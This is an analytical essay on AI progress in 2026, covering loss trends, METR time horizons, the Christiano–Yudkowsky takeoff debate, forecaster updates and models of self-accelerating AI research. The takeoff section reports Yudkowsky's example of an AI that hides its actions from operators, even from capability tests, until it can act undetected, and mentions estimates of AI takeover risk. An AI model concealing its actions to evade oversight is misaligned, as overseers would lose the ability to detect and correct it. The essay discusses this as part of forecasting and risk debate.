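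*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models, measured as the logarithm of perplexity. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2 percent a year before the change and 14 percent a year after it. On the fitted lines, loss fell more between February and November 2026 than it had from GPT-3.5 until that February.

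Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index, the MCI, shows a break matching the sevenfold acceleration in loss. The two kinds of measure have now diverged twice. In 2024 the capabilities index sped up while OpenAI's loss hardly moved, and in 2026 loss began falling faster while the index stayed on trend. Anyone who tracked only one of them would have missed one of the two changes.

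METR hypothesized in a research note on 5 December that the explanation may be differences in how well models use a long series of output tokens, the pieces of text they produce. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. A model could become much better at predicting single tokens without improving as much at using them in a long chain of reasoning.

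The break may also have less to do with AI speeding up research than it seems. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. gw thinks the default explanation, until someone shows otherwise, should be that OpenAI fixed those problems, applied what its researchers had learned in the meantime, and used computing power it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

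We can test this explanation by seeing whether the recent rate lasts. If OpenAI was catching up, the best guide to its long-run pace is the average over the whole period, which is between 0.04 and 0.05 a year on the fitted lines. That is about twice the old rate but less than a third of the recent one, so the fall in loss should slow sharply once OpenAI has caught up. If AI is producing the gains, the fast rate could continue or increase.

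The record has other weaknesses. It covers only 13 models, and OpenAI measured them on a small sample of its own code. Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, and the figures may not correct for this.

Records from other companies would help. Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different data, so one can't directly compare Anthropic's loss with OpenAI's, but one can compare how the rate of improvement changes within each company. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but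 warns that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

### When the tests run out

A more practical problem with time horizons is that the best models now succeed at almost everything in the test. By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A model that can do week-long tasks and one that can do month-long tasks would get similar results on a test whose longest task takes 30 hours, so an acceleration beyond that point could look like a plateau.

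Longer tasks are expensive to test on people. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. Time is an even harder limit. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to four months of full-time work in under two years. Timing one person on one such task would then take as long as the models needed to double their horizon again.

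In November 2026 METR released a larger set of tests, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

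Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in much of coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because the result may take months to appear and people may disagree about whether it was good. If AI cannot do that part of research, a rapidly growing time horizon on checkable tasks would make AI seem closer to taking over all of research than it is.

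Open-ended tasks are also slow to grade, since METR's researchers had to read and judge the proposed evaluations themselves. And a result of zero is very weak evidence of how far away success is. Nobody could have told from the March 2026 scores on ARC-AGI-3 that a model would pass 70 percent by November. Likewise, models that have not yet designed one useful evaluation might start to within a year or still be failing in a decade.

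## Does smooth progress so far count against a fast takeoff?

Most new models so far have been only somewhat better than the last, and many people expect this to continue because tests are slow to show an acceleration. This record is good evidence against a fast takeoff in which a program leaps from mediocre to superhuman with nothing in between. It is weak evidence against a takeoff that becomes fast only once AI does most of AI research, because the years before such a takeoff would look much like the past few.

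### Christiano's case for forerunners

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds contains the best-known argument that progress should stay smooth. He expected very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI because someone will probably build a slightly worse version first. That version would be nearly as useful, so it would bring nearly as much economic growth and military power.

Christiano supported this with an argument about investment. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train a less capable one that could still transform it, because the investors would have earned six months of enormous profits. In his 2021 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, he added that by then the industry would probably be investing trillions of dollars, so it would already have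 found the easy gains. He thought leaps like AlphaGo's happen when a large laboratory enters a field where individuals working alone had written the best programs, and that even AlphaGo's leap equaled only a few years of ordinary progress.

Yudkowsky argued that a nearly complete technology can have much less than its full effect. He said chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of humans' brain technology but far less than 10 percent of the impact (Yudkowsky and Christiano). He also pointed out that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions.

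Christiano responded to the comparison between chimpanzees and humans by arguing that evolution had not selected for the ability to build power stations, and that traits not under selection can change very quickly. AI developers work directly on making their systems useful, so he argued that usefulness should rise more evenly. Yudkowsky replied that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change in brain design produced a huge range of new abilities, and AI developers might come across a similar change.

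The language models released since that debate have gradually become more general, which fits Christiano's view better. But this doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who could say that no developer has yet found the design that would set off a fast takeoff.

Yudkowsky also gave an example in which ability rises smoothly but behaviour does not. Suppose an AI wants to act against its operators and can hide 95 percent of what it is doing. It will not act, because the operators would catch it. A slightly better AI that can hide everything has no such reason to wait. Anyone judging these systems by their behaviour would see no warning, even though each was only a little more capable than the one before. Tests of how well the AI can hide its actions might give some warning, unless it hid that ability too.

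### Smooth on which graph?

Yudkowsky's other objection was that people can find a smooth trend in hindsight however sudden a takeoff was, so finding one is weak evidence that the takeoff was gradual. He wrote that "there will be some way to look over the development history" and point to earlier systems that seemed to lead up to the takeoff. AlphaGo, for example, added little to existing AI techniques, so a graph of techniques would look smooth, but he thought a graph of Go-playing strength would not.

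Christiano answered that people should choose the graph first. He suggested measuring how quickly the computation needed for a given task falls, or how a Go program's Elo rating rises with time and research spending. In a later discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he asked Yudkowsky to predict what a graph of chess programs' strength would look like, and whether neural networks would show up as a noticeable jump. He also objected to Yudkowsky's habit of saying that events had surprised gradualists, because to claim that "you've got to be able to say something in advance".

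He guessed that revenue from Codex, an early coding assistant from OpenAI, would climb quickly to under $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two.

Christiano's guess can now be checked. Starting from $10 million in September 2021, annual doubling gives about $200 million by February 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was by then earning over $2.5 billion a year, nine months after its release. Codex and Claude Code are different products, so the comparison is loose, but Christiano's guess was too low by more than a factor of ten for the coding-assistant business as a whole. Revenue rose suddenly even though the models behind these tools had improved in steps. This fits poorly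 with a theory in which slightly worse versions are nearly as useful, since the coding assistants of 2024 earned far less. These figures don't give Yudkowsky's view much support either, because his prediction allowed almost any outcome.

The larger disagreement has the same problem. Yudkowsky expected world output to keep growing at about its usual rate until the world ended abruptly, so ordinary growth isn't evidence against his view. He said that a year of 10 percent world growth clearly due to AI would count in Christiano's favour, but growth in 2026 is only about 3 percent. Yudkowsky then asked what could count in his own favour before the end of the world. Christiano tentatively suggested AI running into obstacles on the way to human level, or a sudden jump in a field that people cared about, but they did not settle on a test.

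METR's time horizon partly meets Christiano's standard. METR published it in early 2025, before most of today's models existed, so nobody could have chosen it to make their progress look smooth. Later models have mostly followed the fast trend that began in 2024, rather than the slower one that fits the longer record. Mythos is the main candidate for a jump. The measure therefore supports the claim that progress comes in small steps, but it gives little reason to expect those steps to come slowly.

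### The period that the record doesn't cover

Many who expect a fast takeoff reply more simply that they expected the fast part to begin once AI could do AI research with little or no human involvement. They never predicted large jumps while people were doing the research. If so, the smooth record comes from before the period their prediction covers, and it would be a mistake to treat it as settling the debate.

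Christiano thought this stage would arrive gradually too. If some AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, he argued, there would have been another, years earlier, that could do it in a month, "so that would have been the one to foom". He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were. It made no sense to him that people would still be doing the research when AI could double its own capability in ten seconds.

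He granted one exception. A sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then suddenly started. The AI would have kept improving in the meantime, so it would begin that research at a level far above human researchers. A pause in AI-run research could have this effect if companies kept building more capable models for other purposes and then ended the pause all at once.

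This is a strong argument against expecting an obscure program to become superintelligent overnight, but a weak argument for a long takeoff. In the debate, Christiano imagined AI doubling the speed of all AI research, doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. He later spoke of doubling times of 12, 6 and 3 months. If that series continued, all the doublings after the first would take less than a year in total, so his smooth takeoff could be fast by the one-year standard.

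If AI that is merely helpful at research comes before AI that is great at it, as Christiano argues, there should be a period when AI speeds up research by a third, then by half, then twofold. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, roughly fits this pattern. The finding supports Christiano's claim that weaker forerunners come first. It also makes a fast takeoff more likely, because those forerunners are now helping to build what comes next.

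### A worked example

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much the smooth record should change someone's mind. They multiply their initial probability for each hypothesis by the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the results to add up to 100 percent.

Take three hypotheses that someone considers equally likely at first. Takeoff may be slow throughout. It may be fast once AI does the research, after smooth progress until then. Or it may come as a jump with no forerunners. The numbers below are only illustrative:

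| Hypothesis | Chance before | Probability of smooth progress so far | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow throughout | 33% | 0.95 | 49% |
| Fast once AI does the research | 33% | 0.80 | 41% |
| A jump with no forerunners | 33% | 0.20 | 10% |

The smooth record counts heavily against the jump, reducing its probability by more than two-thirds. It barely separates the slow hypothesis from a takeoff that turns fast once AI does the research: the two started out equally likely, and the slow hypothesis is now ahead by only about 1.2 to 1. The total probability of either kind of fast takeoff has dropped from 67 to 51 percent, but the probability of the kind that turns fast once AI does the research has risen.

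Yudkowsky would probably dispute the 0.2, since he expected little unusual before the end. If smooth progress also had a probability of 0.8 under the jump hypothesis, the three chances would become 37, 31 and 31 percent, and the record would be almost no evidence. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's view implied that if AI can leap from useless to overwhelming, an odd prototype should leap from no value to enormous value in some fields. The shortage of such cases is the main reason to choose a low probability.

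Successive releases are also not independent evidence. While people still do most of the research, both hypotheses predict ordinary releases, so a tenth ordinary release adds hardly anything to the first nine. Treating the ten as independent would overstate the evidence. If each favoured the slow hypothesis by 1.2 to 1, together they would appear to favour it by more than five to one.

Evidence about AI's effect on research is much more informative. Suppose a speed-up like the one METR reports had a probability of 0.6 if takeoff will be fast once AI does the research, and 0.2 under each of the other hypotheses. Starting from the chances in the last column, the fast hypothesis would rise to 68 percent and the slow one would fall to 27 percent. A slow takeoff could also include a twofold speed-up that then levelled off, so someone might reasonably raise the probability under that hypothesis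 to 0.4. The result would then be 53 percent for fast and 42 percent for slow. In both cases, if METR's measurement is right, it shifts the odds between fast and slow more than the whole record of smooth releases does.

### Christiano's calculation from revenue

Christiano once did a similar calculation with revenue. He supposed that someone who believes in a fast takeoff expects AI's yearly revenue just before it to be between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each of the six factors of ten equally likely. When he wrote, he expected revenue of about $1 billion in 2023, which would mean that AI had passed two of the six without a takeoff. The believer would have put a third of their probability on a takeoff before that point, so the evidence favoured a slow takeoff by 3 to 2.

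At their recent rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $150 billion a year. By the same method, AI has passed about 70 percent of the range, and the evidence favours a slow takeoff by more than 3 to 1.

One critic replied that you can't predict the revenue of present-day AI from a belief in a fast takeoff, just as you can't predict how quickly tritium decays from the law of conservation of energy. The critic expected language models to level off and some other kind of AI to cause the takeoff. Christiano answered that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must think ordinary AI won't transform the world first, because if it did, the takeoff would be slow by definition.

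Christiano's reply is convincing, but he recognized that people who expect very powerful AI soon can avoid it. They don't need to believe in any such limit, because they think revenue won't have time to grow. Several prominent forecasters now hold that position. If revenue kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach about $600 billion by the end of 2027 and would need about three years to reach $10 trillion. Growth in AI revenue is therefore decent evidence against a takeoff that begins with an obscure program in somebody's basement, but no evidence against one that begins next year inside a company earning tens of billions.

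### How forecasters changed their minds in 2026

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, publishes its forecasts with dates and reasons, so readers can see what kind of evidence changed them. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with what had happened in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Progress on quantitative measures was about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The best score on a test of real programming problems was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85 percent. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

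In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 percent of that pace, the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Daniel Kokotajlo expected the transition to take about one year, and Eli Lifland about two. So people who thought progress was too slow to match the scenario still did not conclude that the takeoff would be long.

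Over the next six months, their dates moved earlier. The table gives the date by which each of them thought there was a 50% chance of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
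| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change came mainly from faster growth in METR's time horizon and from the strength of Claude Opus 4.6. By August, events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and the group described its timelines as only slightly shorter. It had also corrected its model so that a company has to train a new AI before it can benefit from better algorithms. This made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model because, as Toby Ord says, each round of improvement takes time.

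Then METR published its report on Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

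All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo's forecast moved about a year earlier, since he had previously given a 50 percent chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029. Lifland's moved much more. In August he gave a 50 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030, and he now expects a superhuman researcher, which is harder to achieve, at least two years before that.

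The new date depends only partly on further acceleration. If AI kept improving at its recent pace, the group's simplest projection would still put the arrival of a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Extending the growth in Anthropic staff's self-reported productivity gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from using only the runs of the full model that match METR's estimate, and it moves later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May.

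These changes only partly fit the worked example. Over the seven months from January to August, new results, mostly about programming, led each forecaster to move their date for an automated coder about two years earlier, so ordinary progress can move a forecast a long way. But in November, the forecasters moved their dates for a superhuman researcher a year or more earlier within days of a single report on how much AI was helping with research, which they called their biggest reason for the change.

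### Did they change their minds too much?

The model gave the reported result less than a 4 percent chance, so either the model or METR's estimate was wrong. The authors mostly concluded that their model was wrong and began looking for the reason. Whether that was right depends on how much one trusts METR's estimate.

Suppose someone accepted the 4 percent before reading METR's report. If METR would report a result like this 70 percent of the time when the speed-up is real and 10 percent of the time when it is not, that person should now put the chance that it is real at about 23 percent. If the false-positive rate is 1 percent instead of 10, the chance is about 74 percent. These rates are invented, but the higher false-positive rate is not absurd, because METR itself would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall speed-up were as low as 1.3. Someone as confident as the AI Futures Project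 must either trust METR a great deal or doubt the 4 percent.

There were good reasons to doubt the 4 percent figure. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing fast internal progress for months, and asked what people had expected a report from inside Anthropic to find. He thought many of them were revising their views later than they should have. He also worried that some had gone too far, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 percent, though not far under.

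Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts covering the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. Todd's own forecasts, which extrapolated the trend to the end of 2026, were also too slow. Progress in that period was mostly gradual, but its speed still surprised people who had relied on it being gradual.

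The strongest evidence on the other side comes from new OpenAI and Google figures on how long a task their AI can complete in real research work with 80 percent success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these figures with forecasts. Extending METR's time horizons to the latest models gives a task length 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The task lengths forecast in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times either company's figure.

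How much a gap of that size matters depends on how fast the real figure is growing. METR's horizon has recently doubled about every three months. If the horizon for real work grew equally fast, a factor of 33 would put it about fifteen months behind. But Ramez Naam found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than either projection, so the gap is widening. If that continues, AI could improve smoothly and rapidly on benchmarks for years without becoming able to run a research project.

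The remaining disagreement is smaller than it looks. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a conversation between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gave about 20 percent. Both agreed that this was not a huge difference, and that even a 20 percent chance calls for a serious plan.

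### How far Christiano has moved

In 2018 Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30 percent, defining it as world output doubling within one year before it has doubled over a four-year period. He later raised his estimate to between 40 and 50 percent. Almost all of the increase was for cases close to the line between fast and slow. He still didn't share Yudkowsky's view, and he thought the chance of a very abrupt leap had kept falling, to below 10 percent.

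His reason was that AI's economic output already seemed to be more than tripling each year. Tripling is roughly the rate that separates a slow takeoff from a fast one on his test, if AI's output is simply added to everyone else's. He expected the real takeoff to be slower than this implied for several reasons, mainly that people and AI produce more together than they would separately.

In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said he expected AI itself to accelerate progress (Nichols, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). He also said there was a high risk of an AI takeover, meaning AI seizing power from people, within three years.

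A week later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, Patel 2026), he estimated "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He was speaking for himself, not for the board. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin 2026), he changed his view because of METR's finding and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. He called on companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect the algorithms from theft.

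Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano, the leading gradualist, as saying there is "very little chance" of making the transition in a way that looks smooth. Christiano was explaining why people would probably have to slow the process down, so he seems to have meant that it would be chaotic, not that AI's abilities would jump. His main short-term worry was that AI would take over more and more of AI development, which would rapidly increase both the amount and the quality of research. Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the dates, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

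Christiano's original argument depends heavily on the dates, though, because forerunners can transform the economy only if they have time to earn money and spread. In 2021 he told Yudkowsky that he wouldn't trust his own forecast much if the world changed beyond recognition as early as 2025, because some of its assumptions would have failed. Superintelligence in 2027 would come only two years after that. Even if each model on the way to it were only a modest improvement on the last, most hospitals, factories and government offices would still be working out how to use the models of 2025.

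## What decides whether an acceleration runs away or levels off?

AI may already be speeding up AI research, but the acceleration may not last. Better AI can do more research, and the research yields better AI, but each further improvement is harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating if AI's contribution to research grows faster than this difficulty, but speeds up for a while and then levels off if the difficulty grows faster.

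Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages. A more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable AI. The loop could fail at any stage. Better models might not be much better at research, or the extra labour might have too few chips to run experiments on. Doubling the effort might bring only a small gain, because researchers have already made the easy improvements. For example, removing duplicated text from training data helped a good deal, but a developer can do it only once (Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*).

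### How much does each doubling of research buy?

In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used a single number to address whether an acceleration runs away or levels off in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* The number, a returns parameter called r, is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the research done so far, so each doubling takes more work than the last. Software is twice as efficient when the same chips can do twice as much useful AI work.

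Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1.2, the next doubling of efficiency takes 1.78 times as much research as the last one, and twice as many researchers finish it in 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.8, the next doubling takes 2.38 times as much research, so even the larger workforce needs 1.19 times as long. In general, each doubling takes

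2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The dividing line is r = 1, which corresponds to a growth exponent p of 1, since p = 2 − 1/r. The last column of the table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

| r | p | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | 74 months |
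| 1 | 1 | 2 times | the same | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 19 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 10 months |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.19 times | 0.59 times | 7 months |

If the AI researchers duplicated some of each other's work, the time ratios would be closer to 1, but the dividing line would not move.

A loop can run away slowly. In this example, ten doublings take more than a year and a half at r = 1.2. Growth can also be fast at first in a loop that later levels off. If automating research cut the time for the first doubling to one month, efficiency would grow 32-fold in about seven months even at r = 0.8.

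Companies also keep buying chips. With r at 0.8, efficiency can settle into doubling four times for every doubling in the number of chips. Those four doublings and the one in chips make five doublings of research effort, which is enough to produce the four doublings of efficiency (0.8 × 5 = 4). If the number of chips doubled every year, efficiency would rise 16-fold a year, compared with an estimated threefold or so today. Most people would call that very fast, even though growth would not have run away.

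To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli collects the published estimates. Eth and Davidson used doubling times in several fields to get a range of 1 to 4. A 2024 study estimated 0.83 for chess programs, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Of these last three estimates, only the one for language models has a range entirely above 1 (1.07 to 3.21).

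All these figures come from years when companies were adding chips as well as researchers. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the chips, in which case r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing.

### Chips for experiments and time for training

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. In Ajeya Cotra's formula, algorithmic progress is the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. If experiment compute is fixed, twice as many researchers produce only 1.41 times as much progress. The threshold for a runaway acceleration then rises from r = 1 to r = 2, just above the central estimate for language models. At r = 1.89, each doubling would take about 2 percent longer than the last.

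One reply is that more efficient software reduces the computing power many experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them. If the number of useful experiments doubled along with the number of researchers, the dividing line would return to 1. But this doesn't help with ideas that researchers can test only in very large training runs. Tadepalli reports that estimates of how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research range from hardly at all to quite easily.

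METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled even though its training compute was not growing any faster. Davidson thinks this counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless computing power grows faster. It doesn't test the more moderate view that computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this.

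Training time slows an acceleration in a different way, because it limits how often the AI researchers improve but not how much they improve each time. The existing models can keep looking for improvements during a training run. If they find enough in three months to double efficiency three times, the next run can use all of them at once, for an eightfold gain. The company can also use better training methods to finish a run sooner.

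### Tasks that AI can't do yet

As in the wider economy, tasks that only people can do limit how much AI can add to research. But the tenfold limit for AI that does 90 percent of the work applies only when tasks can't substitute for each other at all. The limit is higher if plentiful work can partly make up for scarce work. For instance, a team that isn't sure which version of an experiment is best could try a hundred of them if it had unlimited programmers. With the degree of substitution Tadepalli assumes, AI that does 90 percent of the tasks could multiply research output by up to about 370.

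Tadepalli, an economist at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), built a model to address this problem. Most earlier models treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In those models, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks.

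With fixed chips and a fixed human staff, progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks almost for free while everyone waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow. The two conditions are

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort > 1

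capability returns = growth of the human ceiling ÷ growth of research effort > 1

The human ceiling is the most research a company could do if it had unlimited AI labour for the tasks AI can handle. It rises as AI learns to do more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency therefore doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of research staff. This is a gain of about 2.1-fold, barely more than the twofold gain the loop needs.

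Capability is harder to measure, because no public list of AI research tasks records which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. He calculates from the times people took on 96 of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. He credits 46 percent of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more training compute, which the scenario holds fixed. This gives a capability return of 3.45, meaning each doubling of research raises the human ceiling about 11-fold.

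That estimate of the capability return may well be too high. AI research includes judgements that are hard for reasons other than how long they take, and METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful. But even if the true return is only a third of the estimate, it would not be what limits the loop.

Both central estimates are above 1, but both are very uncertain. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges:

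| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too weak. The finding that efficiency is the limiting factor in 80 percent of the simulations is more reliable. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent. A lasting acceleration occurs in 85 percent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

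Estimates of this rate differ by more than a factor of ten. Better algorithms alone have cut the computing power needed to reach a given score on a graduate-level science test by about 3.2-fold a year. But a team that retrained older AI designs studied a gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023, and found that all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes that depend on scale. The remainder is about 9 percent a year. If this lower figure holds when chips are fixed, the efficiency return is about 0.1, a tenth of what the loop needs.

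The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, which makes a lasting acceleration look easier. But it also leaves out the full automation of research, and it treats AI with better judgement than any human researcher as merely more efficient. Both of these choices could make an acceleration look harder than it is.

### Data and the physical world

Intelligence can't speed up everything that research depends on. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), the programmer George Hotz argues this from experience. He helps make a device about as complex as a mobile phone, and has had to deal with wrong parts, warped chips and equipment that fails after twenty minutes. However intelligent the people or machines waiting for them are, a boat from China takes three weeks to arrive and a chip takes three months to make.

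This is a strong objection to rapid growth in factories or robots. It is weaker against a loop in which AI improves its own software on existing chips, since that loop doesn't depend on physical deliveries. The software loop could still run short of information. An AI can test a new training method in a data centre, but finding out whether a drug works requires testing it in patients.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's report is evidence only about the automation of AI research. The report didn't examine the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that equals the best experts in every field, which may take data from those fields. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) also disputes the common assumption that general superintelligence would arrive soon after AI research is automated. Reed notes that the industry used to pursue general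 intelligence but has narrowed its efforts to coding and AI research.

But AIs that are much better at research might find ways to learn from far less data, as people do. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, whose contributors include Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, notes that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research. Automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The paper cites preliminary evidence that the loop of AI improving AI could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. Millions of researchers might well work out how to learn from little data, but they could not finish a five-year drug trial in a month. AI might therefore pass the best AI researchers long before it passed the best doctors.

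### Naam's case that the loop is far too weak

The technology writer Ramez Naam made the most thorough sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He accepts that AI is superhuman at some narrow tasks and already helps to improve itself, but he doubts that this help can compound, even if AI does all the research.

Naam argues that real research is much harder than benchmarks, so large gains in AI's scores bring sharply diminishing returns in useful work. Ideas also get harder to find, so keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources. Companies may need better AI just to keep improving as fast as they do now. From the available data, including figures from OpenAI, Naam concludes that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, "let alone run away".

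Naam's loop would be weak compared with the Chicago reactor's. A self-sustaining loop has a k of 1, and Naam's would have a k between 0.1 and 0.2. A 10 percent improvement would lead to another 1 or 2 percent, then to a fraction of that, for a total of between 11 and 12.5 percent.

Naam still expects AI to progress incredibly fast compared with other technologies. He says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He also says researchers need better data. The blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, calls himself agnostic about an intelligence explosion and expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" with or without one.

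About six weeks before METR published its report on Anthropic, Naam wrote that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. If AI accounts for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, the loop is probably stronger than he estimated. But a loop that levels off could still produce a doubling, and Naam's later comparison of benchmarks with real research work supports his starting point. His estimate also agrees with the lowest figure for efficiency progress, which would give the loop about a tenth of the strength it needs to run away. Measuring how much efficiency improves without larger training runs would help show whether Naam or those who expect an explosion are right.

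### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra reached nearly the opposite conclusion in November. She wrote that a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds. If AI now lets researchers do a year's work in about a month, better AI should soon let them work even faster, and their work will produce better AI sooner.

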